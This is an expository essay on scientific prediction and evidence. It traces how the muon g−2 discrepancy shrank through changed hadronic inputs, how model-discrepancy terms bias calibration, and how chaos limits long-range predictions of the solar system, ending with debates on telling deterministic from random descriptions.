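The Muon g−2 Theory Initiative, an international group of physicists, publishes a consensus prediction of the muon's anomalous magnetic moment. Its first prediction was 116,591,810 ± 43 (all values here are in units of $10^{-11}$), published by Aoyama, Asmussen and colleagues in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (2020). Brookhaven National Laboratory had already measured 116,592,089 ± 63. Fermilab's first result was 116,592,040 ± 54, in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021). Three years of Fermilab data gave 116,592,055 ± 24, in *Measurement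 of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.20 ppm* (2023).

On 28 May 2025 the Theory Initiative posted a new prediction of 116,592,033 ± 62 in *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model* (Aliberti, Aoyama et al., 2025). Six days later Fermilab announced its final result of 116,592,070.5 ± 14.8, described in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 127 ppb* (Aguillard, Albahri et al., 2025). The table compares each prediction with the average of the Brookhaven and Fermilab measurements.

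| Year | Prediction | Average measurement | Gap | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 116,591,810 ± 43 | 116,592,089 ± 63 (Brookhaven only) | 279 ± 76 | 3.7 sigma |
| 2021 | unchanged | 116,592,061 ± 41 | 251 ± 59 | 4.2 sigma |
| 2023 | unchanged | 116,592,059 ± 22 | 249 ± 48 | 5.2 sigma |
| 2025 | 116,592,033 ± 62 | 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5 | 38 ± 63 | 0.6 sigma |

The 2023 paper reported a gap of 5.0 sigma because it compared the prediction with Fermilab's result alone. The team also warned that an updated prediction would probably shrink the gap.

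Three things changed between 2023 and 2025, and the next table introduces them one at a time.

| Change | Gap | Combined sigma | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2023) | 249 | 48 | 5.2 sigma |
| Final measurement | 261.5 | 45 | 5.8 sigma |
| Prediction rises by 223 | 38.5 | 45 | 0.8 sigma |
| Prediction's own sigma grows from 43 to 62 | 38.5 | 63 | 0.6 sigma |

The new measurement made the disagreement worse. Nearly all of the improvement in agreement came from the shift in the predicted value. If the prediction had kept its old value and only become less certain, the disagreement would still have been a little over 4 sigma.

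The shift was 5.2 times the error that the Theory Initiative had quoted in 2020. Bailey's survey found that quoted measurement errors prove too small far more often than a normal distribution allows, and the error quoted for this calculation was also too small.

The formula Costa used for Neptune shows how much this matters for a claim of new particles. Suppose a rival to the Standard Model adds an unknown contribution, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 250. The 2023 figures favour the rival by about 70,000 to 1, whereas the 2025 figures favour the Standard Model by 3.4 to 1.

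### Two ways to calculate one term

Almost all of the shift came from hadronic vacuum polarization, an effect in which a photon near the muon can briefly turn into hadrons, particles such as pions that interact through the strong nuclear force. This effect contributes only 0.006% of the anomaly but nearly all of the prediction's error. The leading part of its contribution rose by 201 units between 2020 and 2025, and most of the remaining increase came from another hadronic effect. The purely electromagnetic part, which makes up more than 99.99% of the anomaly, has an error of only 0.2 units.

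One way to calculate the hadronic term uses experiments that collide electrons with positrons. These collisions also produce a photon that can turn into hadrons, so the rate at which they produce hadrons determines the effect on the muon:

$$a_{\text{had}} = \left(\frac{\alpha\, m_\mu}{3\pi}\right)^2 \int \frac{\hat K(s)}{s^2}\, R(s)\, ds.$$

Here $m_\mu$ is the muon's mass, $s$ is the square of the collision energy, $R(s)$ is the rate of hadron production relative to a standard rate, and $\hat K(s)$ is a known function that varies slowly. Dividing by $s^2$ gives most of the weight to low energies, where the most important collisions produce a pair of pions. With this method, the prediction depends partly on other measurements, so any systematic error in them passes into it.

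The other method, lattice calculation, starts from the theory of the strong force. Physicists replace continuous space and time with a grid of points, use supercomputers to calculate the effect for several grid spacings, and extrapolate to a spacing of zero. In 2020 the lattice average for the leading term was 7,116 ± 184, too imprecise to be useful, so the Theory Initiative chose the collision figure of 6,931 ± 40. In 2021 the Budapest-Marseille-Wuppertal (BMW) group published the first lattice result with an error below 1%. Other groups then checked the part of the calculation least prone to systematic error. Their results agreed with one another but not with the collision data.

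The collision data also became less consistent when CMD-3, a detector in Novosibirsk, measured a higher rate of pion pairs than earlier experiments had. In 2020 the Theory Initiative had dealt with smaller conflicts by enlarging its error estimate. By 2025 it could no longer form a meaningful average of the collision data and had found no scientific grounds for rejecting any data set, so it used the lattice average, 7,132 ± 61, for the leading term.

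If the 2025 prediction had kept the 2020 collision figure for this term, the final measurement would be 5.5 sigma from the prediction. The choice of input therefore determines whether there is a serious misfit. As with the plates that Dyson set aside in 1919, everyone knew by 2025 which choice would remove the gap. But the Theory Initiative's reasons were independent of the muon measurement, since the collision experiments contradicted one another and several lattice groups had reached similar results. The agreement among lattice groups is good evidence, but they use related methods and could share an error.

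A physicist could doubt the 5 sigma gap without being confident in the lattice result. If someone in 2023 had given the lattice figure (as later averaged) a 10% chance of being right and the collision figure 90%, the Bayes factor for the rival with unknown particles would have fallen from 70,000 to about 2, because the measured value is unsurprising under the Standard Model if the lattice figure is right. The possibility of error weakened OPERA's evidence against relativity in the same way, but there the possible error was in the measurement.

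### What remains unresolved

Later work has not settled the conflict. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026), in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, give the same measured value and still compare it with the 2025 prediction. They write that physicists must explain the disagreement between the two hadronic figures before making a firm comparison with theory. Stokes, Cotellucci and colleagues (2026), in *BMW/DMZ calculation of the hadronic vacuum polarisation for the muon magnetic moment*, have reduced the error in the leading term to 0.45% and report no remaining tension with the muon measurement.

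But as lattice calculations improve, they conflict more sharply with most of the collision data. In *Higher-order hadronic vacuum polarization contribution to the muon $g-2$ from lattice QCD*, Beltran, Conigli and colleagues (2026) calculated a smaller, higher-order hadronic correction. Their result differs by 4.6 sigma from the collision-based value when CMD-3 is left out. *Short-Distance-Free Leptonic $g-2$* (October 2026) still described the disagreement as persistent. It proposes a comparison that uses the electron's magnetic anomaly to isolate the low-energy hadronic effects. This would need better measurements of that anomaly and of $\alpha$. An experiment in preparation in Japan will measure the muon's anomaly by a largely different method, but it can show which calculation is right only if one already trusts the Standard Model.

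Someone who trusts the Standard Model can reverse the reasoning. If there are no unknown particles, the measured anomaly requires a leading hadronic term of about 7,170 ± 18, which agrees with the lattice average and is 5.5 sigma from the 2020 collision figure. This inference is legitimate, but it already uses the muon measurement, so the agreement cannot also count as a test of the Standard Model.

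The agreement is also a weaker test than the experiment's precision suggests, because the prediction's uncertainty is 4.3 times the measurement's. A new particle that added 100 units to the anomaly would typically produce a misfit of only 1.6 sigma. Even a perfect measurement would reduce the combined sigma only from 63 to 62 units.

### A term for the model's own error

The quoted error of a prediction covers only the faults that its makers thought of and could estimate. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian calibration of computer models*, developed a general method for predictions from imperfect models. They write a reading $y_i$, taken at a setting $x_i$, as

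$$y_i = f(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + \epsilon_i.$$

Here $f$ is the model's computed value, $\theta$ is an unknown physical quantity in the model, and $\epsilon_i$ is the measurement error. The new term, $\delta$, is the discrepancy between the model and reality when $\theta$ has its true value. Like Kaufmann's shared error, $\delta$ does not average away when a reading is repeated at the same setting, but it comes from the model and can change with the setting. Kennedy and O'Hagan treat $\delta$ as an unknown curve and give it a prior called a Gaussian process. Under this prior, the discrepancy at each setting has a normal distribution, which they centre on zero, and nearby settings usually have similar discrepancies.

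Brynjarsdottir and O’Hagan (2014), in *Learning about Physical Parameters*, use a simple machine to show why the extra term matters. The machine turns effort $x$ into work. Its model is a straight line, $\theta x$, where $\theta$ is the efficiency the machine would have without friction. The true efficiency is 0.65, but friction reduces the real output to

$$\frac{0.65\,x}{1 + 0.05\,x}.$$

The loss is 1% at an effort of 0.2 and 17% at an effort of 4. The table shows the typical result of fitting the straight line, with no discrepancy term, to evenly spaced readings over that range with a measurement error of 0.01.

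| Readings | Estimated efficiency | Distance from the true 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.563 ± 0.0012 | 70 sigma |
| 31 | 0.565 ± 0.0008 | 110 sigma |
| 3,001 | 0.566 ± 0.00008 | 1,100 sigma |

More data make the experimenter more certain of a wrong answer. If someone else had a correct theory that set the efficiency at 0.65, these data would seem to refute it overwhelmingly. The same problem occurs in models of blood flow. *Learning Physics between Digital Twins with Low-Fidelity Models and Physics-Informed Gaussian Processes* (2022) reports that researchers who fitted a simple model of the arteries to data from a more detailed one consistently underestimated both physical quantities in the simple model. When they added a discrepancy term, their ranges included the true values for every simulated patient, though some ranges were wide.

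The kind of check that Gelman and Shalizi recommend would reveal the fault in the machine's model. With 31 readings, the real output is about 5 standard deviations above the fitted line at an effort of 2 and 9 below it at an effort of 4. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends adding a discrepancy term when the misfits form a smooth pattern like this.

But adding the term creates the opposite problem. For any efficiency, some curve $\delta$ makes the model fit perfectly. At an effort of 4, the discrepancy must be −0.43 if the efficiency is 0.65, but only about −0.09 if it is 0.565. If the efficiency is zero, the discrepancy must supply all of the machine's output. The readings fit all these combinations equally well, so the answer depends on the prior for $\delta$. A prior that only gives more weight to small discrepancies favours 0.565 over the true value of 0.65, which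 needs a larger correction.

The remedy is to include knowledge about how the model fails. An engineer who knows that friction matters little at low effort can require the discrepancy to start at zero and grow slowly, so that the low-effort readings count most in estimating the efficiency. *Physical Parameter Calibration* (2022) reports that Kennedy and O'Hagan's method performs well on the simple machine with such an informative prior, but that the necessary conditions on the discrepancy's slope are hard to obtain in practice.

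The muon experiment measures a single number, so there is no pattern of misfits to examine. In 2023, adding a discrepancy term with a standard deviation of 115 units, about one part per million of the anomaly, would have reduced the misfit from 5.2 sigma to 2 sigma. Muon data alone could not show whether the term represented an error in the hadronic calculation or an unknown particle, since either would shift the number in the same way. Deutsch would object that a term that can take any value explains nothing. The lattice calculations did better because they gave the hadronic correction a definite size without using the muon's magnetism, so the collision experiments could contradict it, and most do.

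## The planets over millions of years: a deterministic theory without a sharp prediction

The muon's predicted magnetism is uncertain because physicists can only approximate the calculation. They can calculate the planets' motion far more accurately, but over tens of millions of years the prediction still loses its sharp peak because nobody knows exactly where the planets are now. A small error in the height hardly changed the falling ball's predicted time, but the planets' motion is chaotic, so small errors in the starting conditions grow exponentially.

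### An error that doubles at every step

The logistic map is a simple model of how an animal population changes from one year to the next. One version of it repeatedly replaces a number $x$ between 0 and 1 with $4x(1-x)$. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then 0.9943. The rule is deterministic because each number fixes all the later ones.

Writing $x$ as $\sin^2\theta$ shows what happens to an error. Because

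$$4\sin^2\theta\,\cos^2\theta = \sin^2 2\theta,$$

each step doubles the angle $\theta$, and so doubles any error in it. Suppose we know that the starting value is 0.3, with a normally distributed error whose sigma is one millionth. The sigma of the angle is then also about a millionth (of a radian). It grows to 0.001 after 10 steps, 0.04 after 15 and 1.1 after 20. Since $x$ takes the same value again whenever the angle grows by π, the prediction at step 20 already covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

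By step 21, the starting value has practically no influence on the prediction. Every angle is almost equally probable, which gives $x$ the density

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\pi\sqrt{x(1-x)}}.$$

About 20% of the probability lies below 0.1, another 20% above 0.9, and only 6% between 0.45 and 0.55. A starting measurement a thousand times more precise would delay this spread by only 10 steps, whereas a better instrument permanently narrowed the peak for the falling ball.

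### From 15 metres to the width of an orbit

The French astronomer Jacques Laskar discovered in 1989 that the inner planets behave in a similar way. At that time, the only direct calculation of the whole solar system with realistic forces covered 44 centuries. Laskar (2012), in *Is the Solar System stable?*, explains that he got further by averaging out the planets' movement along their orbits and following only the slow changes in the orbits' shape and tilt. The equations had 153,824 terms, but a computer could solve them in steps of 500 years and cover 200 million years in a few hours.

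An error of 15 m in the Earth's position grows roughly tenfold every 10 million years. It reaches about 150 m after 10 million years and 150 million km, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, after 100 million. At this rate an error doubles about every 3 million years, as it does in one step of the rule above. Other astronomers confirmed this rate in 1992 with a direct calculation over 100 million years.

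Measuring the Earth's position ten times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about 10 million years. *On the Dynamical Stability of the Solar System* (2008) calculates that a difference of about $10^{-42}$ m in the Earth's position today, far less than the width of a proton (about $10^{-15}$ m), would grow to 150 m in 500 million years. Hoang, Mogavero and Laskar (2021), in *Chaotic diffusion of the fundamental frequencies in the Solar System*, put the limit of reliable calculation at about 60 million years.

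Neglecting small forces makes a prediction inaccurate in the same way as errors in position do, so a prediction over tens of millions of years needs many auxiliary assumptions. Nathan Kaib and Sean Raymond concluded that passing stars disturb the planets enough to affect reconstructions of the Earth's past climate. *No influence of passing stars on paleoclimate reconstructions* (2025) finds no such effect over the past 56 million years and attributes the earlier result to a model that left out the Moon and the Sun's slight flattening.

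### Computing 2,501 futures

A single calculated path means little beyond 100 million years, so astronomers calculate many and count how often each outcome occurs. In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau published 2,501 calculations of the next 5 billion years, roughly the Sun's remaining lifetime. The starting conditions differed only in the size of Mercury's orbit, in steps of 0.38 mm, so the whole set spanned about a metre. All of these starting conditions were compatible with what astronomers knew about the planets.

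In most of these futures the planets carry on much as they do now. In about 1% of them, Mercury's orbit becomes extremely elongated. Eccentricity measures this elongation, from 0 for a circle to nearly 1 for a very long, thin ellipse. Mercury's is now 0.21 and would have to exceed 0.7 for the planet to hit Venus. According to the final count in *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021), it exceeded 0.9 in 21 of the 2,501 futures, and Mercury collided with Venus in 6 of those. In one future, all four inner planets' orbits became unstable after about 3.3 billion years. Laskar and Gastineau calculated 201 slight variations on that case, and the Earth collided with Mars in 29 of them and with Venus in 18.

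The 2009 study spaced its starting points evenly, which is an arbitrary choice of error model. Hoang and colleagues used Laskar's averaged equations to test how much such choices matter. They calculated 120,000 solutions in 12 sets, varying between sets which planet's orbit they altered and by how much. The distributions differed at first but nearly coincided after 350 million years. In the earlier cases, the error model mattered most in the tails. For the planets, its influence fades over time, as in the logistic map, although their distribution keeps widening slowly instead of settling.

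The method of calculation matters more. Zeebe (2015), in *Dynamic stability of the Solar System*, found that different numerical algorithms gave statistically different results for Mercury, a difference that must come from the calculations. Abbot, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Simple physics and integrators accurately reproduce Mercury instability statistics*, ran 5,500 new simulations and compared them with three older sets, including Zeebe's. One older set gave a higher rate of instability, probably because its time steps were too long. The other sets agreed, although they differed in their time steps and in whether they included the Moon and Pluto. Together, their 9,601 simulations give Mercury about a 0.1% chance of becoming unstable within 3 billion years and about a 1% chance within 5 billion.

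The 1% figure still depends on what the model includes. Kaib and Raymond (2025), in *The Influence of Passing Field Stars on the Solar System's Dynamical Future*, estimate that passing stars raise the odds by 50–80%. *Long-term instability of the inner Solar System* (2022) tests simplified equations that approximate the forces by a series of terms. Versions with terms up to the sixth degree or higher reproduce the 1% to within a factor of two, but a version that stops at the fourth degree gives one unstable orbit in 108,000. Leaving out general relativity raises the odds.

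| Model | Chance that Mercury's orbit becomes unstable within 5 billion years |
|---|---|
| Laskar and Gastineau, 2009 | 0.8% |
| Four sets of calculations combined | about 1% |
| With passing stars | about 1.2–1.8% |
| Only terms up to the fourth degree | about 0.001% |
| Newton's gravity without relativity | about 60% |

### What the long run can test

Over short spans, these theories make sharply peaked predictions that can fail badly, as Newton's did for Mercury's perihelion. Over billions of years, general relativity rules out far less. It gives an event such as Mercury colliding with Venus in 4 billion years a probability of less than 1%. If that happened, a rival theory that had given it a probability of 1 would be favoured by a likelihood ratio of more than 100. If Mercury survives, as it does in 99% of the calculated futures, a rival could gain almost nothing over general relativity.

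The last row of the table lets us compare a short test with a long one. With relativity, Mercury's perihelion advances by 5.58 arc-seconds per year instead of 5.15, which is further from Jupiter's rate of 4.25. If the two rates were closer, Jupiter's pulls would build up over long periods and stretch Mercury's orbit. Laskar finds that without relativity, the chance of a collision within 5 billion years is 60%. Since Mercury still exists, he calls this an additional indirect confirmation of general relativity.

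Mercury's survival is only weak confirmation of Einstein's theory. If the past 4.5 billion years were about as dangerous as the next 5 billion, Mercury had a 99% chance of surviving under Einstein's theory and a 40% chance under Newton's, which gives a Bayes factor of 2.5. Poor's single reading of the perihelion advance gave a factor in the billions, even with the fatter-tailed error model.

Rocks offer a better test over long spans. Changes in the Earth's orbit alter the climate, which leaves repeating layers in sediment. These layers record how fast the orbits of several planets were turning. The Libsack rock core shows that one cycle shortened from 2.4 to 1.2 million years at some point between about 90 and 83 million years ago. In the solutions of Hoang and colleagues, such a change has a 7.7 ± 4.5% probability of happening in that period. Even a rival theory that predicted the change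 with certainty would be favoured by a factor of only about 13. But in a solar system without chaos the cycles would stay constant, so the change would be strong evidence of chaos, provided that geologists have read the core correctly.

Older lake sediments from eastern North America, about 210 million years old, give similar evidence. The rates that geologists inferred for Mercury, Venus and the Earth lie near the peaks of the calculated distributions, while the rate for Mars lies towards the tail. Hoang and colleagues could not calculate a likelihood from this comparison, because nobody had estimated the errors of the geological figures.

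Some quantities can be predicted over much longer periods than the Earth's position can. The Earth's orbit becomes more and less elongated in a cycle of about 405,000 years, which depends mainly on Venus and Jupiter. Hoang and colleagues find that the length of this cycle 400 million years ago is uncertain by only 0.4%, or about 1,600 years. If rocks of that age showed a cycle of 430,000 years, the discrepancy would be about 15 sigma, before allowing for errors in dating the rocks. But *Applying Astronomical Solutions and Milanković Forcing in the Earth Sciences* (2024) reports that a resonance can make this cycle unstable too, so the true distribution may have a longer tail than the 0.4% suggests.

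### Can observation tell a chaotic law from chance?

If the theory's long-run predictions are only probabilities, a theory in which chance really governs the planets might make the same ones. Werndl (2009) proves in *Are Deterministic Descriptions And Indeterministic Descriptions Observationally Equivalent?* that, for many deterministic systems, an indeterministic theory can make the same predictions.

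One of her examples is a particle that bounces between mirrors and keeps returning to a square. At each return, its distance from the left edge, as a fraction of the square's width, has doubled, and any whole-number part is dropped. Doubling a binary number moves its digits one place to the left, so someone who records only whether the particle is in the left or right half of the square reads off the binary digits of its starting position, one at a time. If all starting positions are equally probable, each digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independently of the others, exactly as with tosses of a fair coin. The same is true of the logistic map if the observer records only whether each number is above or below a half.

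The observer can rule out the coin by measuring more precisely. If the square is divided into 16 smaller ones, the particle can move from any of them to only two of the 16, so successive readings are no longer independent. Werndl proves that, under mild conditions, no sequence of independent tosses can match a deterministic system at every level of precision. But a Markov process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present one, can still match the particle. Here it would choose between the two possible squares with equal probability. This works however small the squares are, so for any given precision there is a random process that the observer cannot distinguish from the deterministic law.

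Suppes argued in the 1990s that scientists may therefore choose either description of chaotic motion. The philosopher John Winnie replied that the deterministic one is better, because a random process that matches today's readings may fail when instruments improve and then have to be replaced by a finer one, whereas the deterministic law would not. In *Evidence for the deterministic or the indeterministic description?* (2012), Werndl accepts this argument if observations could in principle become precise without limit, but not if we consider only the observations that are possible now.

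*On choosing between deterministic and indeterministic models* (Werndl, 2013) argues that the deterministic model is preferable in the case it examines, and *Determinism and Indeterminism* (Werndl, 2015) appeals to indirect evidence to choose between such models. For the planets, that evidence would include the deterministic laws' success over short spans in predicting eclipses, spacecraft paths and Mercury's perihelion. A random process made to imitate the planets' long-term motion would match those successes only because its makers had copied the predictions from the deterministic laws.

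The equivalence also requires a probability distribution over starting positions, which a deterministic law does not supply, so the coin-like record comes from the law and that distribution together. An apparently random record does not always mean that errors grow. Werndl shows that when a point moves around a circle in equal steps, each an irrational fraction of a full turn, the previous reading does not determine the next one, even though nearby starting points never move farther apart. A long enough record would still let an observer predict that point's next position almost perfectly, but no record of which half the particle was in would help predict which half it will be in next.

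*On the Observational Equivalence of Continuous-Time Deterministic and Indeterministic Descriptions* (2013) extends the argument to systems that change continuously, as the planets do. Nobody has proved that the planets satisfy the conditions of the stronger theorems, though mathematicians conjecture that the unstable motions of many systems with similar laws satisfy them. Christian Wüthrich concludes in *Can the world be shown to be indeterministic after all?* (2010) that the results from classical chaos don't settle whether the world is deterministic.
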